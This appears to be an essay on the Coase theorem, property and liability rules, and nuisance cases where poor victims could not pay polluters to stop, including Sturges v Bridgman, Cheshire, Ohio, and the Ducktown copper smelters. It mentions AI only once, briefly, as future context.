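# Coasean Bargaining, Property Rights and Harm to Parties Who Cannot Pay

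## Side-effect harm, property rights and ability to pay

A company can kill a farmer's crops with its smoke without knowing that he exists. To get his land, it would have to find him and make him an offer, take him to court or send men to throw him off.

Economists and lawyers have studied side-effect harm such as smoke for about a century, mostly through disputes between neighbours over noise, fumes and dirty water. Much of the work since 1960 starts from the Coase theorem, which claims that with clear rights and costless bargaining, the parties reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the right at the start. An outcome is efficient in this sense if nobody could gain from a further deal without somebody else losing. An efficient outcome can still ruin a party that had no right to sell and no money to offer.

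Expropriation means taking a party's assets because the taker wants them. Incidental harm is damage that an actor causes while pursuing something else, without wanting anything from the victim. If the farmer holds title to his field (a legally recognised claim to own it, valid against other people), he can block a company that needs the field by refusing to sell. Refusing to sell doesn't stop the smoke, because the factory doesn't need anything from him that he could withhold.

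An externality is a cost or benefit that an activity creates for someone who has not agreed to it and neither pays nor is paid for it. Externalities and incidental harms overlap but are not the same. A factory that pays the farmer in full for his dead crops still does incidental harm, but the cost is no longer external because the factory bears it.

The law deals with smoke mainly through nuisance, the branch of law on unreasonable interference with the use of someone's land. The UK Supreme Court, in *Fearn v Tate Gallery* (2023), a case about visual intrusion into homes, described a nuisance as a use of land that wrongfully interferes with the ordinary use and enjoyment of neighbouring land. In *Use of land*, a barrister's note on the judgment, Goudie (2023) explains that the interference must be substantial by an ordinary person's standards, and that even then a defendant who makes only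 a common and ordinary use of his own land is not liable. What counts as ordinary depends on the locality, so the same fumes might be a nuisance in one street and not in another. Because nuisance protects the use of land, it gives little protection to someone who depends on a place without holding any land there.

### Pigou's tax

The Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou made external effects an established part of economics with two books, *Wealth and Welfare* (1912) and *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), as Medema (2020) recounts. In the second book, Pigou describes a person A who, in selling something to a person B, incidentally helps or hurts other people. A cannot charge the people he helps, and the people he hurts cannot make him compensate them. For example, a lamp at a private front door lights the street for passers-by, while factory smoke dirties people's washing. Because A considers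 only his own returns, he puts up too few lamps and makes too much smoke.

Pigou took his figures on smoke damage from a government committee's 1920 report. An expert committee in Pittsburgh had put the cost there at about £4 a head per year. In Manchester, an investigator compared household washing bills with those in Harrogate, a clean town, and found that working-class homes spent an extra 7½ old pence a week on fuel and washing materials, or more than £290,000 a year for the whole city. Pigou thought that many factory owners would have saved money by fitting smoke-preventing equipment, which made better use of fuel, and that only ignorance and inertia stopped them. Because people who cause incidental harm gain nothing from the damage itself, a modest charge may be enough to stop it.

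Pigou proposed that the state discourage harmful investments with taxes and encourage helpful ones with bounties. In the textbook version, the tax equals the damage. To attack this reasoning, Coase (1960) illustrates it with a railway example in *The Problem of Social Cost*. One train a day earns the railway $150 a year and costs it $50 to run. Two trains earn $250 and cost $100. Sparks from each train burn $60 worth of crops along the line. If the railway pays nothing for the crops, it runs both trains, because it clears $150 with two and only $100 with one. But the second train adds $100 of services while using up $50 of the railway's resources and $60 of other people's crops, a total of $110. If the railway must pay $60 a train, it clears $40 with one train and $30 with two, so it runs one.

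Coase objected to compensation because a farmer who can count on the market price for a burnt crop no longer cares whether it burns, and may plant more of it beside the track. A tax on the railway avoids that problem, since the money goes to the treasury and the farmer still bears the loss. But this gives the farmer little reason to favour the tax. He faces sparks from one train instead of two, and gets no compensation unless the government decides to pay him.

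It is unclear whether the tax should be named after Pigou. Aslanbeigui and Oakes, in *On Pigou's Theory of Economic Policy Analysis*, say it is a mistake to think he advocated taxes on externalities. On their reading, he considered a tax linked to the cost of factory smoke as one of several policies, and attached conditions to his judgments on all of them.

Coase credits the economist Francesco Forte with pointing out another oddity. Pigou lists factory smoke among the *unpaid services*, because an owner who spends money on preventing smoke helps his neighbours for nothing. This suggests that the state should pay him a bounty. A tax might clean the air equally well, but it implies that the neighbours already had a claim to clean air, whereas a bounty implies that the owner has a right to emit smoke, which he can be paid to give up.

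### Property rules and liability rules

When a man wants to make noise and his neighbour wants silence, the state must decide which of them has the right to what he wants. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, call this the problem of entitlement. If the state does not choose, the stronger of the two wins. Once it has chosen, it must also decide how to protect the right.

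Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price its holder agrees to. An ordinary house sale works like this: the owner can turn down any offer, for a bad reason or for none. Under a liability rule, anyone may infringe the right who pays damages set by a court or other authority. Compulsory purchase is the standard example. The government takes the same house for a road and pays what it is "objectively" worth, and the owner's protest that he would have held out for more makes no difference. (Calabresi and Melamed also discuss rights that the holder may not sell at all, such as the right not to be a slave.)

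It may seem odd that the law should ever let people help themselves and pay afterwards. The case for it is practical. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract of land in 1,000 parcels, each worth $8,000 to its owner, next to a town whose 100,000 citizens would each pay $100 to have a park there. The land is worth $8 million to the owners and the park is worth $10 million to the town, so everybody could come out ahead. The sale may well fall through anyway. Each owner has a reason to hold out for a bigger share of the spare $2 million, and each citizen has a reason to pretend that he does not much care for parks and let the others pay. A compulsory purchase, with a tax to fund it, gets the park built. *Rethinking Legal Rights*, a law review article, states the general point: under a liability rule, whoever values the right more can *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986)

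 explains, take it without negotiating first and pay damages.

The drawback is that the official price may be wrong. An owner may say that his plot is worth $12,000 to him when his neighbours sold identical ones for $10,000, and nobody can tell whether he is bluffing or really values it that much. In *Resolving Nuisance Disputes*, Polinsky (1980) compared damages with injunctions, which are court orders to stop or limit a harmful activity. When he allowed for strategic behaviour, costly redistribution and courts with imperfect information, he found that neither remedy was generally better.

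Calabresi and Melamed explain why the law might let a polluter pay damages but not a thief. A thief knows what he will take and from whom, so he could make an offer first, and letting him pay afterwards would turn every property rule into a liability rule. A careless driver cannot negotiate beforehand with a pedestrian he has not yet hit. A polluter often knows whom he will hurt, but there may be too many of them to bargain with. The law therefore has a reason to give a farmer a veto over the taking of his field, but only a claim for money when he loses crops as a side effect of someone else's activity. That reason does not apply where the two sides can easily negotiate, and there Calabresi and Melamed see no efficiency case for letting the polluter go ahead without consent.

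Either side of a pollution dispute can hold the right, under either rule, which gives four possibilities:

| Who holds the right | Property rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer | The factory must stop unless it buys his consent | The factory may carry on if it pays damages |
| The factory | The farmer must pay whatever the factory asks to make it stop | The farmer may stop the smoke if he pays the factory's loss, at an official figure |

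If the factory holds the right, the farmer needs money under both rules.

### What a victim needs before it can bargain

For bargaining to protect a victim, the victim may need a recognised right, someone to enforce it, a way to negotiate, and either money to offer or a price that the injurer must pay.

Legal rights determined whether British railways or their neighbours bore the loss from fires started by engine sparks. A railway that ran steam engines without express authority from Parliament was liable for the fires they caused, even if it had not been careless. Most railways had that authority, and an 1860 case about burnt woodland established that it relieved them of liability if they took proper precautions. An Act of 1905 made an exception for farmland and crops, so their owners could claim compensation even when the railway had taken those precautions. Coase uses this history to show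 that the uncompensated damage Pigou deplored resulted from a deliberate choice by the legislature.

A legal right may be worth nothing if it isn't enforced. In Calabresi and Melamed's illustration, Taney owns a cabbage patch and Marshall, who is bigger, wants a cabbage. Marshall will get it unless the state intervenes. "Bigger" here covers all of a party's resources, including brains and friends. They add that, in practice, much of the enforcement comes from a sense of obligation rather than force, and costs little. Victims must also be able to enforce their rights, and the cost of informing them of those rights and getting them into court can be prohibitive.

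Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal. Coase's list includes drawing up the contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. With one factory and one farmer, these costs may be small. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase* gives the example of an American transcontinental railway whose sparks could fall on the land of thousands of farmers. The farmers would have to organise before they could offer the company anything.

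High transaction costs favour whichever side starts with the right, because the other side cannot easily buy it. Calabresi and Melamed suppose a polluter with 10,000 injured neighbours. If the neighbours hold an injunction, it will probably stand even where the pollution is worth more than the harm, because the polluter would have to buy out all 10,000 and any of them may hold out for more money. If the polluter holds the right, the pollution will probably continue even where the harm is greater, because each neighbour waits for the others to pay.

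Willingness to pay is the most a party would and could give to obtain something, so it is limited by the party's wealth. A farmer with $500 in the bank can offer at most that sum plus whatever he can borrow to get clean air, even if smoke is destroying his livelihood. Willingness to accept is the least a party would take to give up something it has a right to, and wealth does not cap it. If the same farmer had a right to clean air, he could ask $50,000 for it or refuse to sell at any price.

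A party holding an enforced right therefore needs no money of its own to bargain with. The factory must buy the farmer's permission, and must stop the smoke if it cannot meet his price. A party without such a right needs at least as much as the factory would lose by stopping and, if there are many victims, enough to cover the cost of getting the others to contribute. A right to damages puts the farmer in between. He does not have to pay, but he cannot refuse the smoke, and the price he would have asked does not affect what he receives.

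The cases that follow differ on these four points. A London doctor held a right that a court enforced, the Cherokee held a recognised title that was not enforced, and the American bison had no owner. Comparing them helps show which protections mattered, and so how much protection human property titles might give against side effects from AI systems far more productive than people.

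## Sturges v Bridgman: the Coase theorem and the victim who cannot pay

In 1865 Octavius Sturges, a London physician, bought the lease of 85 Wimpole Street. Frederick Bridgman, confectioner to the Queen, had his kitchen behind Sturges's small garden and his shop around the corner at 30 Wigmore Street. The two men had no quarrel until 1873, when Sturges built a consulting room at the end of the garden, against the kitchen wall, and found that he could hear Bridgman at work.

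The legal historian Simpson (1996) reconstructed the dispute from sworn statements by the parties and their witnesses. Bridgman had two 16-inch marble mortars, in which a man pounded sugar, almonds and meat with hardwood pestles. One had stood against the wall for 50 or 60 years and the other for 26. Each pestle ran through a support bolted to the wall, and Sturges's surveyor could hardly imagine a better way to carry the sound next door. Sturges complained that the thumping broke his concentration, annoyed his patients and interfered with his stethoscope. Bridgman's experts tried to disprove the vibration by balancing an egg, but nobody on his side denied the noise.

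Sturges asked for an injunction. Bridgman answered that he had made the noise for so long that he had acquired a right to make it, which English law allowed in some circumstances. The courts held that his long use gave him no such right, because the noise only became a nuisance once there was a consulting room. Bridgman cited one earlier complaint, from a sick woman who had asked him some thirty years before not to start until eight in the morning, but the judges thought it too minor to matter. Sturges got his injunction, and the Court of Appeal upheld it in 1879.

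Sturges therefore had a recognised right, a court to enforce it and only one neighbour to deal with. He could afford to sue and did not have to offer Bridgman any money.

### Who harms whom

Coase used the case in 1960 to argue that harm is reciprocal. The mortars hurt the doctor, but silencing them hurts the confectioner, so a judge who protects one man harms the other. Coase thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. He even said that both men caused the damage, since the disturbance required both the mortars and the consulting room.

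He also pointed out that the judgment didn't have to settle how the two men used their premises. Sturges could have sold Bridgman permission to carry on, for any sum greater than what it would cost Sturges to move, see fewer patients or build a wall to deaden the noise. If Bridgman had won, Sturges could have paid him to stop. Coase did not claim that they made such a deal, and Simpson assumes that they did not.

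Simpson objected first to Coase's legal history. Coase believed that the judges had weighed the economic consequences of their ruling, and he had some evidence. The judges wrote that the opposite rule would hold back the development of land for housing. In response to the argument that a newcomer might shut down the tanneries of Bermondsey by building a house there, they said that a nuisance in Belgrave Square would not necessarily be one in Bermondsey. Simpson answered that none of this decided the case. The first judge thought the noise was plainly a nuisance, and the only serious issue was whether Bridgman had acquired a right to make it. Nobody tried to work out what the confectioner's or the doctor's work was worth.

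Simpson also saw no need to give up the ordinary idea that one person harms another. He argued that once we treat every dispute as reciprocal, the possible solutions are endless, and in this case they include the suicide of both men. His more serious example is sexual assault on the streets at night. Women could prevent it by staying at home, but he doubted that this should settle the matter even if it were the cheapest solution. He found it odd that Coase was so wary of government intervention but did not count court decisions as an example of it.

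Coase replied, but Campbell and Klaes (2016), in *What Did Ronald Coase Know about the Law of Tort?*, judge that his reply left the historical criticisms standing. As they describe it, he mainly separated the economist's job from the lawyer's and declined to defend the particular claims in his article. They think Simpson was right about the history but misunderstood the economics. They also argue that nuisance law was a poor illustration of Coase's real subject, voluntary exchange, because a court that decides how much interference is reasonable is fixing an outcome itself, much as a regulator would.

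Campbell and Klaes seem right that Coase's economic argument still holds, because it concerns what people can do after a judgment and so does not depend on the judge's reasons. But Simpson's complaint about reciprocity is harder to dismiss. We cannot infer which side should hold the right from the fact that both have something to lose, and if one side is poor, the outcome may depend almost entirely on who holds it.

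### The theorem in numbers

Suppose the mortars are worth £100 a year to Bridgman and the noise costs Sturges £60 a year. If Sturges has the right to quiet, Bridgman can offer him £80 to accept the noise, and both come out ahead, so the mortars run. If Bridgman has the right to make noise, Sturges will offer at most £60 to stop the mortars and Bridgman will refuse, so they still run.

Now suppose the noise costs Sturges £140. If he holds the right, Bridgman's best offer of £100 is too low and the mortars stop. If Bridgman holds it, Sturges can pay him £120 to stop them. The room is quiet either way, and the right only determines whether Sturges has to pay for it. The same goes for other solutions. If a £30 wall would block all the noise, whichever man lacks the right will build it.

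Coase's main example is about how much harm occurs, rather than whether it occurs. A rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and eat crops worth $1 a ton. The first steer destroys one ton a year, and the second, third and fourth destroy a further two, three and four tons respectively. Coase does not say what a steer earns, so assume that each brings in $2.50 after the rancher's other costs and that he has room for three.

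If the rancher must pay for the crops, the third steer earns him $2.50 and costs him $3, so he keeps two. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer up to $3 to get rid of the third steer, which is more than the rancher makes from it, so he again keeps two. The farmer won't pay him to give up the second steer, because it destroys only $2 of crops and the rancher would want at least $2.50.

Coase argues that a rancher who owes nothing for the damage still has a reason to care about it, because turning down $3 from the farmer costs him as much as paying $3. As long as the farmer is ready to pay, the lost payment is part of the cost of keeping the animal.

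The economist George Stigler named this result the Coase theorem in 1966. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) point out in *Environmental applications of the Coase Theorem* that Coase's own article contains no equations and no formal theorem. They divide the usual version of the theorem into two claims. The *efficiency* claim is that the parties will bargain to an efficient outcome. The *invariance* claim is that the amount of harm will be the same whoever held the right at the start.

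Coase was more interested in cases where bargaining is costly. In the 1960 article he calls costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption" and then drops it. When a deal would cost too much to arrange, he writes, one company might buy both properties and settle the conflict internally, the government might regulate, or people might put up with the harm because every remedy costs more than it saves. He thought economists overrated regulation, but he expected it to be most useful for things like smoke, which affects many people at once. In his Nobel lecture more than thirty years later, he was still urging economists to "study the world of positive transaction costs".

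### A victim with a budget

Cheap bargaining is not enough for the full theorem. The standard proof, which Deryugina and colleagues reproduce, also assumes that there are no *wealth effects*, meaning that how much harm people will put up with does not depend on how much money they have. It treats each party's welfare as a simple sum:

*welfare = m + v(h)*

Here *m* is the party's money, *h* is the amount of harm (smoke, say) and *v(h)* is the value in money that the party puts on that amount. Payments between the parties don't change their combined total, so they settle on whatever *h* makes the sum of their *v(h)* terms as large as possible, regardless of their bank balances. This works only if each side can pay whatever the deal requires. In *The Empirical Accuracy and Judicial Use of the Coase Theorem (Vel Non)*, Farnsworth spells out the assumption that both sides can afford to act on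 their preferences, whatever the legal rule.

Suppose the victims can't pay. A factory gains $100 by emitting smoke. Its neighbours would accept no less than $150 to put up with the smoke, but they have only $40. Bargaining costs nothing, and everybody knows all the figures.

If the neighbours hold the right, the factory can offer them at most $100. They refuse, and the factory stops. If the factory holds the right, the neighbours can offer at most $40, so the factory refuses and carries on.

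With $200, the neighbours could pay the factory to stop. If they value clean air at $150 as buyers too, the two sides might settle on $125. The neighbours may well offer less than $150, since that would leave them only $50 to live on, but any offer above $100 can work. The factory now stops whoever holds the right, as the theorem predicts, although the neighbours are $125 poorer if they had to pay it to stop.

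Neighbours who have no money can still stop the factory if they hold the right, because refusing requires no money. Without the right, they have nothing to offer the factory, which would carry on even if the smoke earned it only one dollar and did a thousand times as much harm.

| Neighbours' wealth | Neighbours hold the right | Factory holds the right |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Factory stops | Factory runs; the neighbours can offer nothing |
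| $40 | Factory stops | Factory runs; the best offer is $40 |
| $200 | Factory stops | Factory stops; the neighbours pay $100 to $150 |

A factory with the right to pollute will stop only if clean air is worth more to its neighbours than the factory gains by polluting, and if they own enough to pay the factory more than that gain.

All six outcomes are Pareto efficient, meaning that no further deal could help one side without hurting the other. Where the factory has stopped, restarting it would earn $100, which isn't enough to compensate the neighbours for their $150 loss. Where it runs, stopping it would cost its owner $100, and neighbours with $40 or nothing can't compensate him. When the neighbours have $40, they get clean air or smoke depending only on who started with the right, so the theorem's invariance claim fails, although its efficiency claim is true in both cases.

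Coase's own test, maximising the value of production, suggests something like comparing the neighbours' harm with the polluter's profit. The result depends on how the harm is measured. The neighbours would demand $150 to sell a right to clean air, which is more than the $100 profit, but they could pay only $40 to buy that right. A court that wants to give the right to whoever values it most has to choose one of these figures, and the choice decides the case. Simpson reports a related point from critics on the left, that if property starts out very unequal, trade will not necessarily bring assets to the people who could make the best use of them. He adds that Coase does not address it.

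Running out of money is the extreme case of a wealth effect. A right has value, so giving it to the neighbours makes them richer, and richer people usually want more for putting up with smoke. But even with the right, a very poor family may sell its clean air cheaply because it needs the cash, though the factory's owner at least needs its consent.

Even when poverty plays no part, people in many experiments demand more to give up a mug or a chocolate bar than they would pay to get one. Farnsworth gives the example of an overbooked flight. If the airline offers $200 to anyone who will leave two hours later, few may volunteer, but if it charged passengers $200 to keep their seats, many who could easily afford it would probably refuse. Some researchers attribute this gap to ownership itself (the *endowment effect*). Whatever the cause, the gap tends to keep rights with whoever the law first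 gave them to.

Borrowing might solve the neighbours' problem. They have $40 and need a little over $60 more. If the smoke is killing $150 of crops, a lender might advance the money and take repayment from the harvest. If it is ruining their sleep or their lungs, removing it may not produce any cash to repay the loan, and the lender can't repossess clean air. Even neighbours with crops may struggle to borrow, since the lender has to trust that the harvest will come in and that the factory will keep its promise. And if the $100 is the factory's profit for a single year, they'll need as much again next year.

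### Charging for restraint

An injurer who holds the right can charge the victim for holding back, and the more damage it threatens, the more it can charge. Coase noted that his rancher might build up a bigger herd before negotiations start, so that the farmer pays more to shrink it. If the rancher is liable instead, the farmer might spend $11 planting a crop worth $10 in the path of the cattle, hoping the rancher will pay him to leave the strip empty. Coase treated these as manoeuvres before an agreement and thought they had no effect on how people would use the land in the long run.

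Pitchford and Snyder (2007) show in *The Identity of the Generator in the Problem of Social Cost* that the assignment of property rights can have lasting effects even when bargaining over the harm is costless. In their model, one party invests before the other arrives, so the two can later bargain over the harm but not over the investment. Suppose an airport has the right to make as much noise as it likes. If talks with a nearby homeowner fail, it will fly as many planes as suits it, so building a longer runway, or one closer to his house, strengthens its bargaining position. It may overbuild for that reason alone. A homeowner with a right to silence can't strengthen his position by building a grander house, because if talks fail there is no noise, and the airport loses the same amount whatever his house is like.

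In the smoke example, the factory can profit by increasing the harm it could do. Suppose the neighbours have $200, and the two sides always set the price of stopping the smoke halfway between the factory's $100 gain and the neighbours' $150 loss, which is $125. For $10, the factory can install a dirtier chimney that would raise the neighbours' loss to $190. The price then rises by $20 to $145, so the factory makes a $10 profit from a chimney it never uses.

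Pitchford and Snyder conclude that who generates the harm can matter, despite Coase's point that harm is reciprocal. They find that it may be more efficient to give an injurer a weaker right, such as a right to compensation for cutting its noise, than a right to make as much noise as it wants.

Their real-life example comes from San Francisco in the 1870s. The millionaire Charles Crocker wanted to buy a house that his estate surrounded, but its owner, Nicholas Yung, refused to sell. Crocker built a 40-foot wall around three sides of the house, cutting off its light and air. Yung held out until he died, but his heirs sold. The harm was deliberate, because Crocker used the wall to get Yung's land. Threats of this kind only make sense against someone who has something to give. Neighbours with no money or property are not worth threatening, but they still suffer incidental harms such as smoke.

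### Do people bargain?

Farnsworth (1999), in *Do Parties to Nuisance Cases Bargain After Judgment?*, studied twenty nuisance cases that had gone to judgment, in disputes much like the one between Sturges and Bridgman. He asked the lawyers on both sides whether the parties had bargained afterwards, and none had. None of the lawyers thought the parties would have bargained if the other side had won, either. They said that the parties hated each other, or did not see their rights as something to trade for money.

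As Farnsworth later acknowledged, twenty cases is a modest sample, and the lawyers were guessing about what would have happened after the opposite result. The courts may have given every right to the side that valued it more, leaving nothing to bargain about. People who fight a neighbour all the way to judgment are also unlikely to be typical, and more reasonable neighbours may settle before anyone sues. Still, *Emotional bargaining after litigation* (2024), a laboratory study designed to test the lawyers' explanation, did find some evidence that people close fewer deals after animosity between them.

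Even Coase's cattle example is more complicated in practice. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson interviewed ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, where the law could make either side bear the cost of damage by stray cattle. By Farnsworth's account, neighbours did settle their disputes, but they followed local ideas of neighbourliness rather than bargaining from the legal rule.

Defenders of the theorem can reply, perhaps fairly, that hatred and awkwardness are transaction costs too. But if the term covers anything that prevents a deal, no evidence could count against the theorem.

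The theorem does much better in the laboratory. Deryugina and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment in which Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer put people into groups of two or three. One member of each group, the "controller", chose among several sets of payoffs for the group, and the others could offer part or all of their earnings to influence the choice. When everyone knew the payoffs and there was a single controller, about 90% of the 114 decisions gave an efficient result. A refined version three years later reached 97%. The success rate fell when bargaining was costly, when time was short or when one side knew more than the other.

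*Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) found that property rights had only a limited effect on whether people reached an efficient outcome. Secure rights may therefore matter less in these experiments than the Coase theorem suggests.

But experiments like Hoffman and Spitzer's leave out the victim who cannot pay, because their subjects were bargaining over cash. If a different choice by the controller would earn the other player an extra $10, that player can pay for it out of the $10, as the farmer can repay the loan from the harvest. The family that wants to sleep would gain no money to pay with.

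Outside the laboratory, Deryugina and colleagues found a fair number of bargains over pollution, but they can't tell how typical these are, because nobody systematically records private deals or failed attempts to make them. They also can't tell whether any bargain was the best possible, only that both sides preferred it to no bargain. In nearly all the cases where the polluter paid, it seems to have done so to avoid a court order.

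The victims who paid polluters were mostly well off, or had a government or other organisation to pay for them. Owners in a New York loft building spent $11 million on the air rights next door to save their view. The mineral-water company Vittel signed long-term contracts with 26 farmers whose fertiliser was getting into its spring. The Netherlands covered 34% of the cost of reducing the salt that a French state-owned mine put into the Rhine, slightly more than France paid. In Santa Maria, California, the city taxed residents near a foul-smelling feedlot and used the money to pay the owner to close it. No poor household bought its own relief in any of these cases. The budget example would lead us to expect this, although such deals might also be too small for anyone to write about.

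Whether parties can reach a bargain depends on how many of them there are, as well as on money. Studies of companies drilling into a shared oil field found that four or five companies could negotiate an agreement, ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to step in, and more than twelve couldn't agree on anything.

### Cheshire, Ohio

In 2001 the people of Cheshire, a village of 221 on the Ohio River, began to complain about a blue haze. It came from the Gavin coal plant next door, where the owner, American Electric Power, had just installed equipment to cut nitrogen oxide emissions. The equipment also slightly increased sulphur trioxide emissions, and in some weather the plume sank to the ground. People reported burning eyes, headaches and sores on their lips. The company maintained that its emissions never exceeded any health-based limit.

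The residents hired lawyers, who offered to sell the company most of the village. In April 2002 American Electric Power announced an agreement in principle to buy about 200 parcels of land, including some 90 homes, for $20 million (American Electric Power 2002). It negotiated only with the lawyers, and the residents worked out among themselves how to divide the money, so the company did not have to bargain separately with dozens of households.

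The Independent, in *Power firm buys town for $20m*, reported that homeowners would get about three times the market value of their houses and would have to promise never to sue over damage to their property or health. That multiple may make the offer look more generous than it was, because the market value would already have been low if buyers were avoiding houses next to the plant. The mayor thought that selling normally might have been impossible. An 87-year-old resident said that people were beginning to think they had sold for too little.

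Reports from the time contradict Deryugina and colleagues' claim that the company bought all 90 houses and that everybody left. When the deal closed in September, American Electric Power (2002) said that it was buying most of the parcels and that some owners had chosen to stay. The Los Angeles Times, in *Pollution Fears Power the Sale of Ohio Hamlet to Energy Company*, counted about a dozen holdouts. A few elderly sellers could also stay in their homes rent-free until they died.

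This resembles the bargaining Coase described. A polluter and its neighbours made a deal without a court, and the neighbours received money when they might have had to pay. But the threat of a lawsuit influenced the deal, and a company spokesman admitted that avoiding legal action "did factor into" the decision. The company also wanted land to expand the plant and perhaps to unload more coal barges, so the villagers, unlike many victims of pollution, owned something it could use.

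Beulah Hern, who was 82, turned down $242,000 for her riverfront home and said she would not move for less than $1 million. Her title to the land allowed her to refuse, and the company went ahead without her parcel, but the title gave her no say over the haze from the plant. The company had spent about $7 million on equipment to reduce the haze, but the plant kept running. Binding limits on its sulphuric acid emissions came only later, in a federal lawsuit settlement reported by the West Virginia Record.

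## Ducktown and Atlantic Cement: landowners who were paid but not protected

The villagers of Cheshire settled before any judge ruled on the haze. In Tennessee and New York, landowners took similar complaints to court. The judges agreed that the smoke or dust was a nuisance and that the companies owed the owners money, but they let the companies keep operating.

### Open roasting at Ducktown

Ducktown lies in a mountain basin in the south-eastern corner of Tennessee. Its copper ore was about 20% sulphur, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co.* (1915). The smelting companies had to drive much of the sulphur off, so they broke up the ore, heaped it on wood in the open air and set the wood alight. The sulphur burned to sulphur dioxide, which kills plants and forms an acid when it meets moisture.

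Maysilles, in *Ducktown Smoke* (2008), describes the damage to the basin. Loggers cleared fifty square miles of forest, largely for fuel. The fumes killed crops and the remaining trees, and stopped new ones from growing. Nearly sixty inches of rain a year then washed the soil away, leaving more than thirty square miles of bare red gullies. Farmers began to sue in 1896. They and the owners of timber land eventually filed about 200 suits against the Ducktown Sulphur, Copper & Iron Company (the Ducktown company) and the larger Tennessee Copper Company.

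The Tennessee courts found that neither company wished to injure the farmers. The Ducktown company bought some of their timber, but only after its smoke had killed or damaged the trees and the farmers had to sell the wood or let it rot. Some farmers got as much for the timber as they had paid for the land.

### Less than $1,000 against nearly $2 million

The Supreme Court of Tennessee decided three of these suits together in *Madison v. Ducktown Sulphur, Copper & Iron Co* (1904). The plaintiffs owned small mountain farms, mostly between two and eight miles from the works. The tax value of one man's 80 acres was $80, and that of Isaac Farner's 100 acres was $180. Farner testified that the smoke made his wife cough and gave her headaches, and that he would have to leave if it continued, because he could not support his family there. His witnesses said the smoke had destroyed 30% to 50% of his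 timber, while some of the company's witnesses put the figure at 8% to 10%.

A lower appeal court had ordered the companies to stop for good, but the Supreme Court of Tennessee reversed the order. Judge Neil held that a landowner who proves injury has an absolute right to damages, but that an injunction is at the court's discretion. Before granting one, a judge should compare what each side, and the public, would lose. Lawyers call this *balancing the hardships*. A Tennessee statute of 1901 also allowed courts to find a nuisance and still decline to stop it.

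Some of the farmers had also waited too long. They had put up with the Ducktown company's smoke for ten years while it spent several hundred thousand dollars on its plant. But the claims against Tennessee Copper came only a year or two after the first smoke, so Judge Neil had to weigh the hardships in those cases.

He valued the farms at less than $1,000 in total and the companies' property at nearly $2 million. The two companies accounted for about half of the county's taxable wealth. About 12,000 people depended on the industry, in a district where 200 had lived before it came. On the evidence before him, the only known way to treat this ore was in open heaps, and one company had already spent $200,000 on failed attempts to eliminate the smoke. He concluded that an injunction would close the works and in effect confiscate the companies' property for the farmers' benefit.

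Judge Neil accepted that owning more property does not give anyone greater rights. But he measured each side's hardship largely by the market value of its property, so people with cheaper land had a weaker claim to keep it usable.

The judge did make sure the farmers would be paid. The companies had to pay for the damage done up to the date of each suit, and damage from later smoke would require new claims. Because both companies had mortgaged their property, each also had to post a bond, with a solvent guarantor, for every farmer suing it. A company that failed to do so would face the injunction. The court recognised the farmers' right and was willing to enforce it, but under a liability rule, which entitled them to compensation without letting them block the pollution.

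### Georgia refuses to be paid

Tennessee Copper's works were within half a mile of the Georgia line, and the Ducktown company's were about two and a half miles from it. Georgia asked the state of Tennessee to stop the smoke, without success, and in 1904 sued directly in the U.S. Supreme Court. It dropped that suit when the companies promised not to go back to open heaps, which they were already abandoning. Their move away from open heaps casts doubt on the finding in *Madison*, in November 1904, that this was the only known method. Judge Neil relied on a lower court's findings of fact, which were probably out of date by then.

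The companies then built tall chimneys. Georgia complained that these carried the gas farther than ever and sued again. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Company* (1907), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the state was entitled to an injunction once the companies had been given a reasonable time to finish their work to stop the fumes.

Georgia owned very little of the affected land, and its own financial loss may have been small, which would have weakened its case in an ordinary dispute between neighbours. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered that a state has an interest in all the earth and air within its borders, whoever owns the land. An independent state could use force against a nuisance from outside. The American states gave up that option when they joined the Union, but they did not agree to put up with anything their neighbours might do, so they could sue instead.

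Holmes therefore thought the Court should not lightly make a state give up its rights for money. He also thought the Court had less freedom to balance the hardships than in a dispute between two private parties. If an injunction brought disaster to people outside Georgia, they would have to bear it. Georgia was entitled to decide whether the injunction would do its own people more harm than good.

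Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that Georgia should win, but he objected to treating a state better than a private person who proved the same facts. His objection is hard to answer if only the damage matters, since the smoke was just as bad for an orchard on the Tennessee side. Holmes's answer is that Georgia had surrendered a real power to stop the smoke by force and could expect something in return, a power Isaac Farner never had.

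In making its case, Georgia also had help that a man with a $180 farm could hardly have arranged for himself. Maysilles describes how Will Shippen, a wealthy timber owner, encouraged the state to work with the forest conservation movement, and how government foresters, geologists and chemists contributed evidence.

The ruling gave Georgia something to bargain with, because the state could choose not to enforce an injunction. According to Blumm, in *A Dozen Landmark Nuisance Cases and Their Environmental Significance* (2020), Tennessee Copper agreed to a fund that compensated affected landowners for three years. Georgia held the veto, so it did not have to offer any money. Farnsworth found no deals of this kind, made after judgment, in his twenty nuisance cases.

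The Ducktown company and Georgia could not agree on how the company should run its furnaces, so in June 1915 the U.S. Supreme Court set the terms. The company could let no more than 45% of the sulphur in its ore escape into the air, with a limit of 20 tons a day from April 10 to October 1, when crops were growing, and 40 tons a day for the rest of the year. The Court appointed John McGill of Vanderbilt University as inspector, gave him full access to the plant and its books, and told him to make observations at least once a fortnight. The company had to deposit $5,000 to pay for the inspections.

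In April 1916, after McGill reported, the U.S. Supreme Court relaxed the daily limits to 25 and 50 tons. It kept the 45% cap and required the company to send in sworn records every month.

Even Georgia did not get clean air. The company could release 25 tons of sulphur, in the form of about 50 tons of sulphur dioxide, on any summer day. Relief was also slow. In 1914, seven years after Holmes's opinion, a Georgia farmer in his seventies named B. H. Seabolt testified that smoke from smelters ten miles away parched his peas and beans like a frost. But Georgia had won a limit on the smoke itself, which the Tennessee farmers had failed to get.

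### Selling the sulphur

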